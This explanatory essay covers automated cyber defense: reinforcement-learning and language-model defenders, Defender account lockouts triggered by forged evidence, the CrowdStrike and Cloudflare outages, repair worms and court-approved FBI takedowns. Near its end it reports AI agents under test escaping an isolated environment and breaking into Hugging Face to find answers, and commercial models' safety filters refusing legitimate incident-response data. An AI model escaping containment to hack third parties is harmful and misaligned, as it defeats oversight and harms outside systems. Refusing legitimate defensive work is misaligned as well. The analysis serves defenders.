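When a defender has several possible responses, each has its own threshold of certainty that an intrusion is under way, provided that more alerts always make an intrusion more likely. Hammar and Stadler's defender first revokes users' security certificates, then blocks addresses that the detector has flagged, and finally blocks all outside traffic. Each threshold is at least as high as the one before it, so the last response, which is the most disruptive, requires at least as much certainty as the others.

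The researchers estimated normal and hostile alert patterns from 21,000 steps of 30 seconds each on an emulated network, a working copy with 31 components running real software. They then trained the defender in a simulator and tested it on the emulated network. It stopped almost every intrusion, rarely responded too early, and did much better than a rule that responded to any alert. It performed nearly as well on the emulated network as in simulation. The test was fairly easy, though, because the defender had trained against the same scripted attackers, with alert statistics from the same network. It also learned only when to respond, because the researchers had fixed the order of the responses.

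### The CAGE challenges

The CAGE challenges also require a defender to choose both an action and the machine to apply it to. These public contests, run by a defense research partnership called The Technical Cooperation Program, take place in the CybORG simulator, where a "blue" program defends a network against a "red" one. As *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes, the first two challenges involved a small company network and the third a network of drones. In the fourth, a team of defenders shares the defense of a larger network.

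Reinforcement learning dominated from the start. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the winner of the first challenge trained two policies (learned rules for picking the next action), one against each of two known attackers, and a third policy to choose between those two. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a winning entry's worst average score was −8.09 over 100 steps, in a game that deducts 10 points for every step in which the attacker holds the operational server. The paper concludes that on average the server was never compromised. The score shows only that compromises were rare or brief, since a few bad games could have little effect on the average.

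The second challenge let defenders set up decoys, fake services that lure an attacker, and the winning team from Cardiff University used them whenever the situation called for it, as *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) explains. The simulator had bugs, including one that made it misidentify one type of decoy as another. According to *CybORG++* (2024), which lists such errors, they probably influenced the defenders' strategies. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) explains that a program which learns from a simulator's quirks may do very well there but behave unpredictably on a real network.

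Each game in the fourth challenge lasts 500 steps. Simulated employees do their work and occasionally fall for phishing, which gives the attacker a new way in. The defenders can analyze a machine, remove malicious processes, restore the machine from a clean copy, set up decoys or block traffic between zones. They lose points when employees can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts operations.

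Rice and colleagues reran the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison. KEEP, which represents the network as a graph of connected objects, scored −191. H-MARL Expert, in which one policy chooses among several specialized ones, scored −131. Both results agree with the published scores but are less informative than they seem.

A one-point penalty for each restore, which the challenge's reward tables omit, accounts for 40 of the 51 points separating the defenders on matching games. Scores also vary by chance because the defenders choose partly at random among actions that look promising. Two identical copies of KEEP differed by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 games, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard. Scores varied even more between training runs. After the researchers corrected some faults in KEEP's training program, three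 newly trained copies scored from −317 to −190.

The defenders' performance also depended on the attacker's priorities. Rice and colleagues changed the standard attacker so that it took full control of machines faster, returned to machines it already held and spent more of its time disrupting services. Both defenders lost about six times as many points against this attacker as against the standard one. Real intruders also have the ability and a strong incentive to change their plans.

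### Language models as defenders

A language model needs no training in the simulator and can explain its choices in words. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as defenders in the fourth CAGE challenge. A team using only OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547 across several attackers, while a team of KEEP defenders averaged −493. Against an attacker that focused on disrupting critical services, the language models did worse than no defense.

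The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage. To get realistic behavior, the researchers did not tell the models the scoring rules or that the network was simulated. They also described the restore action as disruptive, and o3-mini, the best-scoring model, then avoided it and set up decoys instead. But some errors were the models' own. In several cases, a model attributed one defender's warning to another.

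The language models took 104 times as long as KEEP, but they can still be much faster than a human analyst. Even if the reported 4,705 seconds covered only one 500-step game, the models needed about nine seconds per step, while an analyst can easily take ten minutes.

The experiment used small models and only two games per setting, and today's models are much more capable. But the AI investigator that Li and colleagues tested gave the wrong verdict 7.8% of the time. At that rate, a company with 300 serious alerts a day would get about 23 wrong verdicts. If software acted on each verdict without review, it would cut off some harmless machines and leave some intruders in place.

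### Trained defenders on a realistic network

Programs usually perform somewhat worse when moved from one environment to another. Saika, Du and Piplai studied this for attacking programs in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026). One group of policies won 60.5% of its games in the original simulator and 45.2% after moving to another without retraining. On virtual machines, transferred policies behaved much like policies trained there, but similar behavior doesn't guarantee similar success. Defending programs may also transfer differently.

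Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about automated defenders in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained the defenders in a simulator, then tested them on a network of 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The network ran real operating systems and a real monitoring tool. Simulated employees sent emails and opened files, and an automated attacker had two hours to break into machines.

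Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait. The defender lost points for each machine the attacker controlled, based on how sensitive the machine was, and for each machine it shut down, based on how much people needed it. Five people with experience in log analysis did the same job with the same two responses.

The table shows the average total cost when simulated employees were active, with the part caused by the defender's own actions in brackets. Lower is better. The "direct" attacker took the fastest route to a payroll server, and the "exploring" one chose its targets more randomly.

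| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 (0) | 10,875 (0) |
| Simple rule that responds to every alert | 9,525 (8,046) | 12,157 (10,107) |
| Trained on clean data | 13,205 (11,770) | 14,270 (12,456) |
| Trained with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones | 5,812 (4,157) | 8,597 (5,565) |
| People | 2,956 (815) | 2,875 (1,069) |

Against the direct attacker, doing nothing had a lower cost than any automated defense, as it did for most of the systems in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. The defender trained on clean data was the best at stopping the attacker but had the highest total cost, because it shut down so much of the network. Adding false alerts to the training made the defender more cautious and cut its total cost against the direct attacker by more than half.

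False alerts were the main problem. With employees active, the monitoring had an average 3.3% chance of falsely registering any given attack step in each 30-second interval, or about eight false reports per attack step over two hours. The people were much better at ignoring these false reports.

The result against the direct attacker also depends on how the cost function weights the two kinds of harm. If the weight on each compromised machine had been 10% higher, the people would have done about as well as an idle defender. The best automated defender would have needed a weight about 3.4 times as high to match the idle defender.

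Five people are a small sample, and the attack was slow enough for them to think. They might have accomplished nothing against the 27-second intruder. But this experiment gives a company little reason to take the decision away from its analysts when an attack takes two hours. Nyberg and colleagues say their approach is still far from practical for a real organization, mainly because it is sensitive to false alerts.

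### Whether supervisors catch and correct mistakes

The operators in the Swedish experiment judged alerts themselves. Supervisors who instead review decisions that software has already made tend to trust the software too much, as the research on missile crews and flight monitoring found.

Security analysts can also misread a correct automated decision. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident from the spring of 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realize that Defender was doing this and mistook the spreading restrictions for an intruder moving through the network. They called in the company's security leadership before further investigation showed what had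 happened.

Defender tags the incidents it disrupts, both in the incident list and on each incident's page. But an analyst who starts from a colleague's complaint about a locked account may not see the tag in time. In this case, supervising the software gave the analysts extra work when they most needed to look for a real intruder.

A supervisor who spots the problem can't fix it if the order doesn't take effect. Rice and colleagues tested this with a scripted supervisor that could see exactly which simulated machines the attacker held and ordered defenders to restore them. CybORG silently discards any order that arrives while a defender is still busy with its previous action. Against the more disruptive attacker, only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL. After an order, the supervisor also waited before trying again, as a person would if they believed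 the order had worked.

When the researchers made the supervisor hold each order until the defender was free, about 99% took effect. With the same knowledge and rule as before, the supervisor then recovered 59% of the extra points that H-MARL had lost to the disruptive attacker, up from 14%. A human supervisor would know far less about the attacker's position, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a person would do. They do show that a supervisor should be told whether an override worked. The Patriot crew had a similar problem, because it didn't know that its battery would fire as soon as the launchers were ready.

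None of this directly measures how often analysts reverse wrong isolations. An experiment could do so by giving analysts a stream of automated decisions, including a few deliberately wrong ones, and recording how many of those they catch and how quickly. The company could include the same test in its fire drills.

### Provoking a defender into shutting down its own network

An attacker can also exploit a defense system that acts automatically. Marcio Enriquez, a student at the security training organization SANS Institute, built a test network with 18 user accounts and imitated a human intruder's behavior across several of them until Defender flagged an attack with high confidence. CSO Online reports that Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's. This cut off access to the domain, the system that manages the network's accounts and logins.

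A precision figure could easily hide this kind of failure. The network did contain attack-like activity, so someone checking Defender's decisions afterward might well count them as correct, but most of the harm came from disabling all the accounts at once. The cost rule also underestimates this harm when software applies it to each account separately. If disabling one employee's account costs $100, the rule puts the cost of disabling 18 at $1,800. That total leaves out the harm of stopping the whole company because nobody can log in, even to the administrator account needed to restore the others.

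An attacker who wants to shut down a company's network might use forged evidence to make its automated defenses do so. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, points out that attackers could also disable administrators' accounts to delay the response to a real intrusion. Forged evidence might work against simpler defenses too. If software blocks any address that appears to send malicious traffic, an attacker may be able to make it block the company's own mail server by faking traffic from that server.

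Microsoft declined to comment on the research but told CSO Online that customers should use exclusions selectively and leave automatic disruption on, because even a few extra minutes can greatly increase the damage from an intrusion. Excluding one administrator account would probably have kept a way into Enriquez's test network. But intruders want administrator accounts most, and Defender would not contain an intruder who took over the excluded one. A company can reduce this risk by keeping a separate emergency account that nobody normally uses, so that any login to it stands out.

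Another safeguard is a cap on how much the software may disable by itself. With a limit of five accounts an hour, 13 of the 18 accounts would have kept working. But an intruder could use up the limit by letting the software disable five unimportant accounts, then continue with a sixth. Microsoft describes a real attack in which the intruders did switch accounts. Defender contained a stolen account before the intruders tried to encrypt files with it, about half an hour into the attack. Later that day, they tried again with other stolen accounts, which Defender also had to contain.

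A cap on automatic account lockouts works better if the software refers further cases to a person than if it stops responding. With a cap of five, the software responds to the first five accounts at machine speed. The sixth waits for an analyst, who can review the five earlier alarms and consider whether an intruder is spreading or someone is trying to trick the company into locking out its own users.

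## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent thousands of companies a faulty update to its security product at once. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A cap on account lockouts limits the damage defensive software can do inside one company, but it doesn't protect against a vendor sending the same mistake to many companies.

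People caused the outage, rather than an autonomous agent responding to an attack. CrowdStrike's engineers write the kind of detection rules that failed, and the company released the faulty ones in a routine update. The case matters for machine-speed defense because a defensive change reached millions of machines faster than anyone could see its effect. An autonomous defender that could change many networks at once would carry the same risk.

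### What the file was for

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on customers' computers. Part of the sensor works in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can monitor almost everything and block malicious programs. When an ordinary program fails, Windows can close it and keep running, but a failure in the kernel usually stops the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updated the sensor in two ways. It released new versions of the sensor's code first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent detection rules separately, in small data files, without these stages. Customers who had chosen to keep an older sensor still received the July file if their version was 7.11 or later.

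The file contained two new rules about named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data and which attackers can abuse. The rules were meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike describes the release as part of regular operations, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done its customers little harm.

### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

Rules of this type could set conditions on 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every earlier rule had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the last field, so the sensor never needed to look for a value there. One of the July rules required a specific match in field 21. When the sensor looked for a 21st value, it read memory beyond the end of the 20-item list and crashed Windows.

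CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes several checks that could have caught the mismatch. The automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in field 21. The program that validates new files assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it approved the file. Four earlier rules had worked on customers' machines, which reassured the company, but their success was no evidence about field 21 because none of them had used it.

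CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of rule in March, using a rule that matched any value. It evidently did not run the July rules on a test computer before release. Doing so would very probably have crashed that computer and prevented the outage.

### Seventy-eight minutes, then ten days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Customers had little chance to step in sooner. Iowa's state security staff identified the error at 12:30 a.m. local time, at least three minutes after the withdrawal, according to Communications Daily (2024). By then the file had affected about 1,400 of the state's servers and 3,300 of its workstations. The governor's office credited the staff's quick work with limiting the initial damage to less than 20% of the executive branch's devices.

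The withdrawal protected only computers that had not yet received the file. The others had saved it to disk, and the sensor's driver loads early when Windows starts, so they crashed again after restarting. Somebody had to go to each computer and repair it by hand. Two days after the release, Microsoft published a tool that started and repaired machines from a USB drive, according to *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97% of its level before the update by July 24, and to about 99% by July 29.

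### Hospitals, flights and emergency calls

The best data on the harm come from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans that the team was already running to watch for ransomware, and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were directly related to patient care, including access to health records, medical images and fetal monitoring.

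One of the two scanning methods found 128 failures that day, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks, so chance explains few of them. By the same method, half of the affected hospital organizations recovered within about five hours. The other method found that 7.8% of services were down for more than 48 hours. The scans can't show whether any patients were harmed. They also cover only organizations that use one company's records software, so the number of affected hospitals may well have been higher.

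At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff switched to paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. Paul Biddinger, the health system's head of preparedness, guessed that perhaps half of the workforce had never really worked on paper. Advisory Board (2024) reports that Mass General Brigham canceled all scheduled nonurgent surgeries, procedures and visits.

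Airlines canceled thousands of flights worldwide, as Tully and colleagues note. MeriTalk lists six US states where the outage affected emergency services. In Phoenix, staff could still answer 911 calls but had to record callers' details by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage*.

### Errors shared across many networks

The 8.5 million affected computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the damage was widespread because many essential services used the same product. Bloomberg Government's *States Face Service Disruptions Amid Global CrowdStrike Upheaval* (2024) counts 41 US states among CrowdStrike's customers.

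When defensive software wrongly isolates one laptop, the employee can usually borrow another, but an error that affects both machines disables the backup too. Suppose that two neighboring hospitals each lose access to their records one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both hospitals are down together one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. If every failure comes from a vendor they share, both are down together about once in 2.7 years. Each hospital has the same number of outages in either case, but when the outages coincide, neither can send patients to the other. Technicians who could help with repairs are also busy at other affected sites.

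Customers of the same security vendor benefit because an attack technique discovered at one of them can become a detection rule for all. That requires the vendor to send updates widely, so a faulty update can also reach many customers at once.

### Cloudflare's outage of December 5, 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. In December 2025 it was protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, software that many websites use. The flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and React's developers gave it the maximum severity score of 10, according to TechInformed (2025).

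Cloudflare (2025) explains that its firewall could hold only 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection. Engineers began raising the limit to one megabyte through a system that releases changes gradually, then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through a different system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

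Turning the tool off exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. The servers correctly skipped the tool's rules but then looked for the results of those rules. When they found none, many returned an error code instead of the website, and visitors saw a blank page.

The failures began at 08:47 UTC and reached their full extent a minute later. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, but it did not reverse the change until 09:11. The outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare acknowledged that its security controls slowed the repair by keeping staff from the tools they needed.

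Once engineers reversed the change, all traffic recovered within a minute because the servers were still running and could receive the correction, unlike the computers that CrowdStrike's file had crashed.

In both cases, the change that caused the outage didn't need to be fast. Cloudflare released the urgent protection gradually but the housekeeping change instantly. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) also notes the irony that the engineers had used a kill switch, a safety feature for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. The post still strongly favors kill switches, which seems right, since Cloudflare had used this one to limit earlier incidents, though never on this kind of rule.

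A longer Cloudflare outage on November 18 came closer to an autonomous failure. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces it to a change in a database's permissions, which led to a faulty file. The file was an automatic update to a machine-learning system that identifies bots, and it went to data centers around the world at once. The network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes.

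### Two release schedules compared

In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a small group of machines, checks for problems, and then sends it to larger groups. This limits how many machines a bad update can harm, but it delays the new protection for the later groups.

Suppose a vendor protects 10 million computers, all online and set to install updates as soon as they receive them. The fast schedule updates 1% of them at once, 10% after an hour and the rest after two hours. The slow schedule updates 0.1% at once, 1% after six hours, 10% after 12 hours and the rest after 24. A faulty update crashes every computer that installs it.

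| Schedule | Crashes if the vendor stops within an hour | Crashes if it takes 78 minutes | Average extra exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | None |
| Fast | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.9 hours |
| Slow | 10,000 | 10,000 | 22.7 hours |

Under the fast schedule, 9% of the computers wait one hour and 90% wait two, for an average of about 1.9 hours (0.09 × 1 + 0.90 × 2). A vendor that reacted as slowly as CrowdStrike did would have sent the update to the second batch before noticing the problem, and crashed ten times as many machines as the first batch alone.

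Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often updates are faulty and how much damage attackers do in the meantime. Suppose one update in 1,000 is faulty and an intrusion does as much harm as 100 crashes. If the vendor stops a faulty update within an hour, the fast schedule prevents an average of 9,900 crashes per update, compared with updating everyone at once. Those crashes would do as much harm as 99 intrusions, so the fast schedule is worthwhile unless the delay lets attackers into more than 99 additional machines out of 10 million.

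Moving from the fast schedule to the slow one prevents only another 90 crashes per update, which do as much harm as 0.9 intrusions. The slow schedule is therefore better only if the additional 21 hours would lead to fewer than 0.9 extra intrusions. That is plausible for an update that collects data on possible attack techniques, but much less so for one that protects against a flaw attackers are already using. Against a worm as fast as Slammer, even the fast schedule would reach most machines too late.

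These figures are based on the same harm per machine whether 10 million machines crash at once or separately. They probably understate the value of the small first stage, because hospitals that fail at the same time can't help each other.

### Rollback, customer control and the later changes

Automatic rollback restores the previous version when measurements such as error rates get worse. It can react within minutes, but it sometimes reverses a good update because of an unrelated problem, which leaves machines exposed for longer. It also works only on machines that can still receive instructions, so if an update makes computers crash on startup, the release system can only keep it from reaching the next group.

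Customers can also control when they receive updates. A hospital might update its office computers first and wait a day before updating those on its wards. The delay leaves the ward computers without the new protection for that day, and it helps only if someone else installs the update first. If every customer waits a day, they are all exposed for longer and learn nothing about the update.

CrowdStrike began releasing detection rules in stages, with a waiting period between stages, and let customers choose where and when to install them. It began testing every new rule and added a check to stop the sensor from reading beyond its list of values. Healthcare Brew reports that the sensor can now detect repeated crashes and start the computer in safe mode, a limited version of Windows.

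Before the outages, Cloudflare released software gradually, with automatic rollback, but did not do the same for configuration changes. It concluded that sending configuration changes everywhere almost instantly was often useful but "rarely necessary". Cloudflare (2026) reports that most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic rollback. A server that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one where possible. When there is no good file, some services let traffic through with less filtering. This keeps websites available, but an attacker who found a way to break the filter might then get past it.

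The safety program itself caused an outage on February 20, 2026. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe new software meant to automate the risky manual task of removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Because of a bug, the software's request for the blocks awaiting removal returned every block, and the software began deleting them all.

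The software worked through the list gradually, so an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. At that rate, it would have withdrawn the rest in about two and a half more hours. No automatic check had stopped it, and restoring the last blocks took more than four hours. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that halts changes that are too fast or too broad, much like a limit on how many accounts a defender may disable in an hour.

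## Automatic responses that reach other people's computers

The hospitals and airlines that CrowdStrike's faulty file took down had chosen to install the product, but other defensive programs have changed computers without their owners' consent, usually because those computers were infected and attacking others. This approach is appealing because an infected machine keeps attacking until somebody fixes it, its owner often doesn't know it is infected, and a repair program can usually get in through the same flaw the worm used.

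### Worms that removed worms

In the summer of 2001, the Code Red worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. On July 19 it infected about 359,000 servers in under 14 hours, according to CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic. In August a second worm, Code Red II, used the same flaw to install a back door that let anyone run commands on each infected server.

Around the beginning of September, two programmers published programs to clean up servers infected with Code Red II. Code Green, by someone using the name Herbert HexXer, tried internet addresses at random, as the worm did. When it found a vulnerable server, it broke in, closed the worm's back door, installed Microsoft's patch and began searching for more servers from there. Markus Kern's CRclean acted only when an infected server attacked a machine running it. It then broke into that server, removed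 Code Red II and installed a copy of itself to respond to the next attack.

CRclean can spread quickly by waiting for attacks when many machines are infected. Suppose 300,000 infected servers each try 10 random addresses a second, out of about 4.3 billion. Each address would receive an attack about every 24 minutes (4.3 billion divided by 3 million is about 1,430 seconds). Each copy of CRclean would therefore produce another about every 24 minutes, and the number of copies would at first double about every 17 minutes. CRclean would add very little traffic because it doesn't have to search for infected machines.

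CRclean also acted on better evidence than most automatic defenses do. A server that sent out Code Red II was infected, and its address was real because the worm needed a two-way connection to deliver itself. But CRclean had no information about what else the server did, or whether its owner could cope if the repair crashed it. Neither program appears to have spread widely, so nobody learned how often the repairs would have gone wrong.

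Two years later somebody tried the idea on a large scale. On August 11, 2003, a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia, also known as Nachi, followed a week later through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. Its author, whom nobody has publicly identified, programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004.

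Welchia did most of its damage by searching for machines to repair. Before attacking an address, it sent a ping, a short message used to check whether a computer is there. Each ping was only 92 bytes, but a company with 1,000 infected computers, each sending 100 pings a second, would have had about 74 megabits per second of extra traffic, enough to fill most of a typical office network link at the time. Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September it got into the State Department's network, and the system for checking visa applicants went down for several hours.

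Many of the computers were safer afterward because they now had the patch. A worm that waited as CRclean did would have caused far less traffic, though it would still have restarted strangers' computers without warning. Nobody could recall Welchia, because it ran on machines its author didn't control, and its expiry date was more than four months away. By contrast, when Cloudflare's software began deleting customers' address blocks in 2026, an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes.

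### MonsterMind

In 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) the year before, told James Bamford of *Wired* about a program called MonsterMind. Snowden said the program was still in development. It would watch traffic entering the United States for signs of a foreign attack, then block the attack and strike back at its source, both without human involvement. The public knows about the program only from Snowden's account, and the NSA declined to comment.

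His objection was that attackers often route their attacks through computers in innocent countries. Someone in China might make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, and the American response might then hit a Russian hospital. (He also objected that the software would have to monitor nearly all private communications entering the country.)

An attacker can mislead software that responds automatically to attacks in two ways. When the attack is a flood of traffic, the attacker needs no reply and can forge the return address. A break-in does need replies, so the address has to be real, but it can belong to a computer that the attacker hijacked earlier. Network operators can filter out some traffic with forged addresses. A hijacked computer is harder to deal with because it really is sending the attack, so the software would identify the right machine but misidentify who was responsible.

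This matters much less for blocking than for striking back. Wrongly blocking the Russian hospital's address cuts it off from American networks, which it may hardly notice, but disabling its server may harm patients and gives the Russian government reason to believe that the United States attacked on purpose. An attacker who understood the rule could also trigger it deliberately, as Marcio Enriquez did in his test of Microsoft Defender, and so choose which country the United States attacked.

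### Commands that a court had approved

US law enforcement has also sent commands to large numbers of strangers' computers, with much better results than Welchia. Its first well-known operation of this kind targeted Coreflood, a botnet (a network of infected computers controlled by the same operators). Coreflood stole passwords and bank details and had been running for nearly a decade. Denning and Strawser, in *Active Cyber Defense*, put its size at over two million computers.

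In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut issued a temporary restraining order against the operators of the Coreflood botnet. The order let the Internet Systems Consortium, a nonprofit, replace the botnet's control servers with its own, and let the government take over the domain names the botnet used. When infected computers contacted the new servers, they received a command that stopped the malware. The malware started again whenever a computer restarted, then contacted the servers and received the same command.

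The order allowed commands only to infected computers in the United States. The FBI gave the addresses of those abroad to foreign police. The new servers recorded the address of each computer that contacted them but didn't collect its contents. The FBI also left the malware in place, partly because deleting it might have had damaging side effects, as Denning and Strawser explain. It gave the addresses to internet providers, who could notify their customers, and Microsoft updated its free removal tool. A couple of months later the FBI did delete Coreflood from about 19,000 computers belonging to some two dozen organizations that had agreed in writing.

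The Justice Department told the court that requests from infected US computers had fallen from almost 800,000 to fewer than 100,000 in a little over a week. The drop overstates the cleanup, because stopped malware sends no more requests until the computer restarts.

The servers sent each stop command automatically, without anyone at the FBI approving it. People had already studied the malware, worked out what the command would do, and persuaded a judge to allow it. Staff could have changed the response or switched the servers off at any time, so this was human-on-the-loop supervision, with strict limits set in advance.

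The second operation followed a wave of break-ins in early 2021. Hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, software that companies use to run their email, and left web shells on the servers. A web shell is a small file that lets an intruder run commands through a web browser. Microsoft released patches on March 2, but patching a server doesn't remove a web shell already on it, and hundreds of web shells were still on servers in the United States in April.

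On April 9 a federal court in Texas issued a warrant that let the FBI remove the web shells without asking the servers' owners first. Agents connected to each web shell, copied it as evidence, and used it to send the server a command to delete only that file. They didn't patch the flaws or look for other malware, according to the Justice Department. Afterward they tried to notify the owners, mostly by email.

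| | Welchia, 2003 | Coreflood, 2011 | Web shells, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | None | Court order | Court warrant |
| Computers affected | Any that Welchia could break into | US computers that asked for instructions | US servers where the FBI had found web shells |
| Change made | Deleted Blaster, installed a patch, restarted | Stopped the malware until the next restart | Deleted one file |
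| What remained | Welchia itself | The malware, inactive | The flaws and any other malware |
| Way to stop it | Expiry date in 2004 | Switch off the servers | Stop sending commands |

Welchia's repair was the most complete of the three. The FBI's narrower commands left more work for the owners, and a server could have had a new web shell the same day if nobody had patched it. But because the commands were narrow, the FBI could predict what they would do, even on computers it knew little about.

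Neither operation was as urgent as missile defense. The warrant came 38 days after Microsoft released its patches. Intruders could use the web shells throughout that time, so acting sooner would have helped, but removing them after a judge had read the application still brought most of the benefit. Machine-speed defense leaves no time for a judge's review, and identifying the attacker can take far longer than the attack.

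### Nine days to identify an attacker

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data sets. Over the weekend of July 11, 2026, an intruder got into its production systems. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

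Software detected the attack when language models sorted through security alerts and several alerts together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face then closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. These responses were all internal and didn't require knowing who the attacker was. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement. When it went public on July 16, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used.

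Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours when it would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data because they couldn't distinguish a company investigating a break-in from someone planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

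The attackers turned out to be agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the agents had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI published a fuller chronology in August.

| Date in July 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Attack takes place | The agents' test is running |
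| 16 | Discloses the attack, source unknown | |
| 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | | Gets an alert about its own research network, and sees no connection |
| 20 | Confirms that credentials OpenAI found match stolen ones | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | | Discloses this publicly |

On July 17, OpenAI, which was responsible for the attack, contacted Hugging Face because it was worried that it was a victim too. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around July 20, and that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. The dates could both be right if Reuters' sources regarded the July 17 contact as a routine customer inquiry and didn't count it. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies"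 but didn't specify them.

The identification depended on comparing the two companies' records. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on a third company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server's name alone would have been weak evidence, because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and an attacker might have been passing through OpenAI's network.

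This match came nine days after the attack began, about 6,000 times as long as the 128 seconds Microsoft Defender needed after the first alarms to isolate a computer at QNET. Better software at Hugging Face would have shortened the identification only to a limited extent, because some of the decisive evidence was on computers that Hugging Face couldn't search.

### What a strike on the first day would have hit

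If Hugging Face had run a system like MonsterMind that struck back at the visible source as soon as it detected the attack on July 11, the most likely target would have been a sandbox, an isolated space for running programs, that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised an account at a second tech firm*, this customer had left its sandboxes open to anyone on the internet, and the agents used them as a base for the attack. Modal says nobody compromised its own platform. A strike would therefore have hit Modal's customer, and a badly aimed one might have hit other Modal customers too.

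The agents also used other people's services, which OpenAI counts as four accounts on four services, including one that relayed traffic and one that stored data, along with public tools such as websites for sharing text and taking screenshots. Disabling the tools would have annoyed their users without reaching the agents. Deleting the files in the agents' storage account would have been worse, because those files later helped OpenAI work out that its own agents were responsible.

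Losing the sandbox might have interrupted the attack for a while, but the agents were running on OpenAI's computers and were already using several outside services. Hugging Face describes an attack that came through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, so most of them would have been gone by the time the software responded.

Losing the sandbox for a few hours would probably have done Modal's customer little harm, because it was running a public test application. But software that struck back automatically would have had no way to determine that. The next attack might come through a clinic's appointment system, which could look much the same to software that has only an address. Hugging Face could also have asked Modal to shut the sandbox down. Modal could find out whose it was and what it did, and the customer could complain to Modal if the shutdown was a mistake.

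A strike that somehow reached OpenAI's network would have hit the source of the attack, but also a company that didn't know it was attacking anyone. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after it began investigating its own alert of July 19, so a phone call on July 11 might have ended the attack. Hugging Face would have needed to know whose agents were attacking it to make that call or to strike accurately.

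### Four features and a ladder

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, and Bradley Strawser, a philosopher, compare defensive actions by four features.

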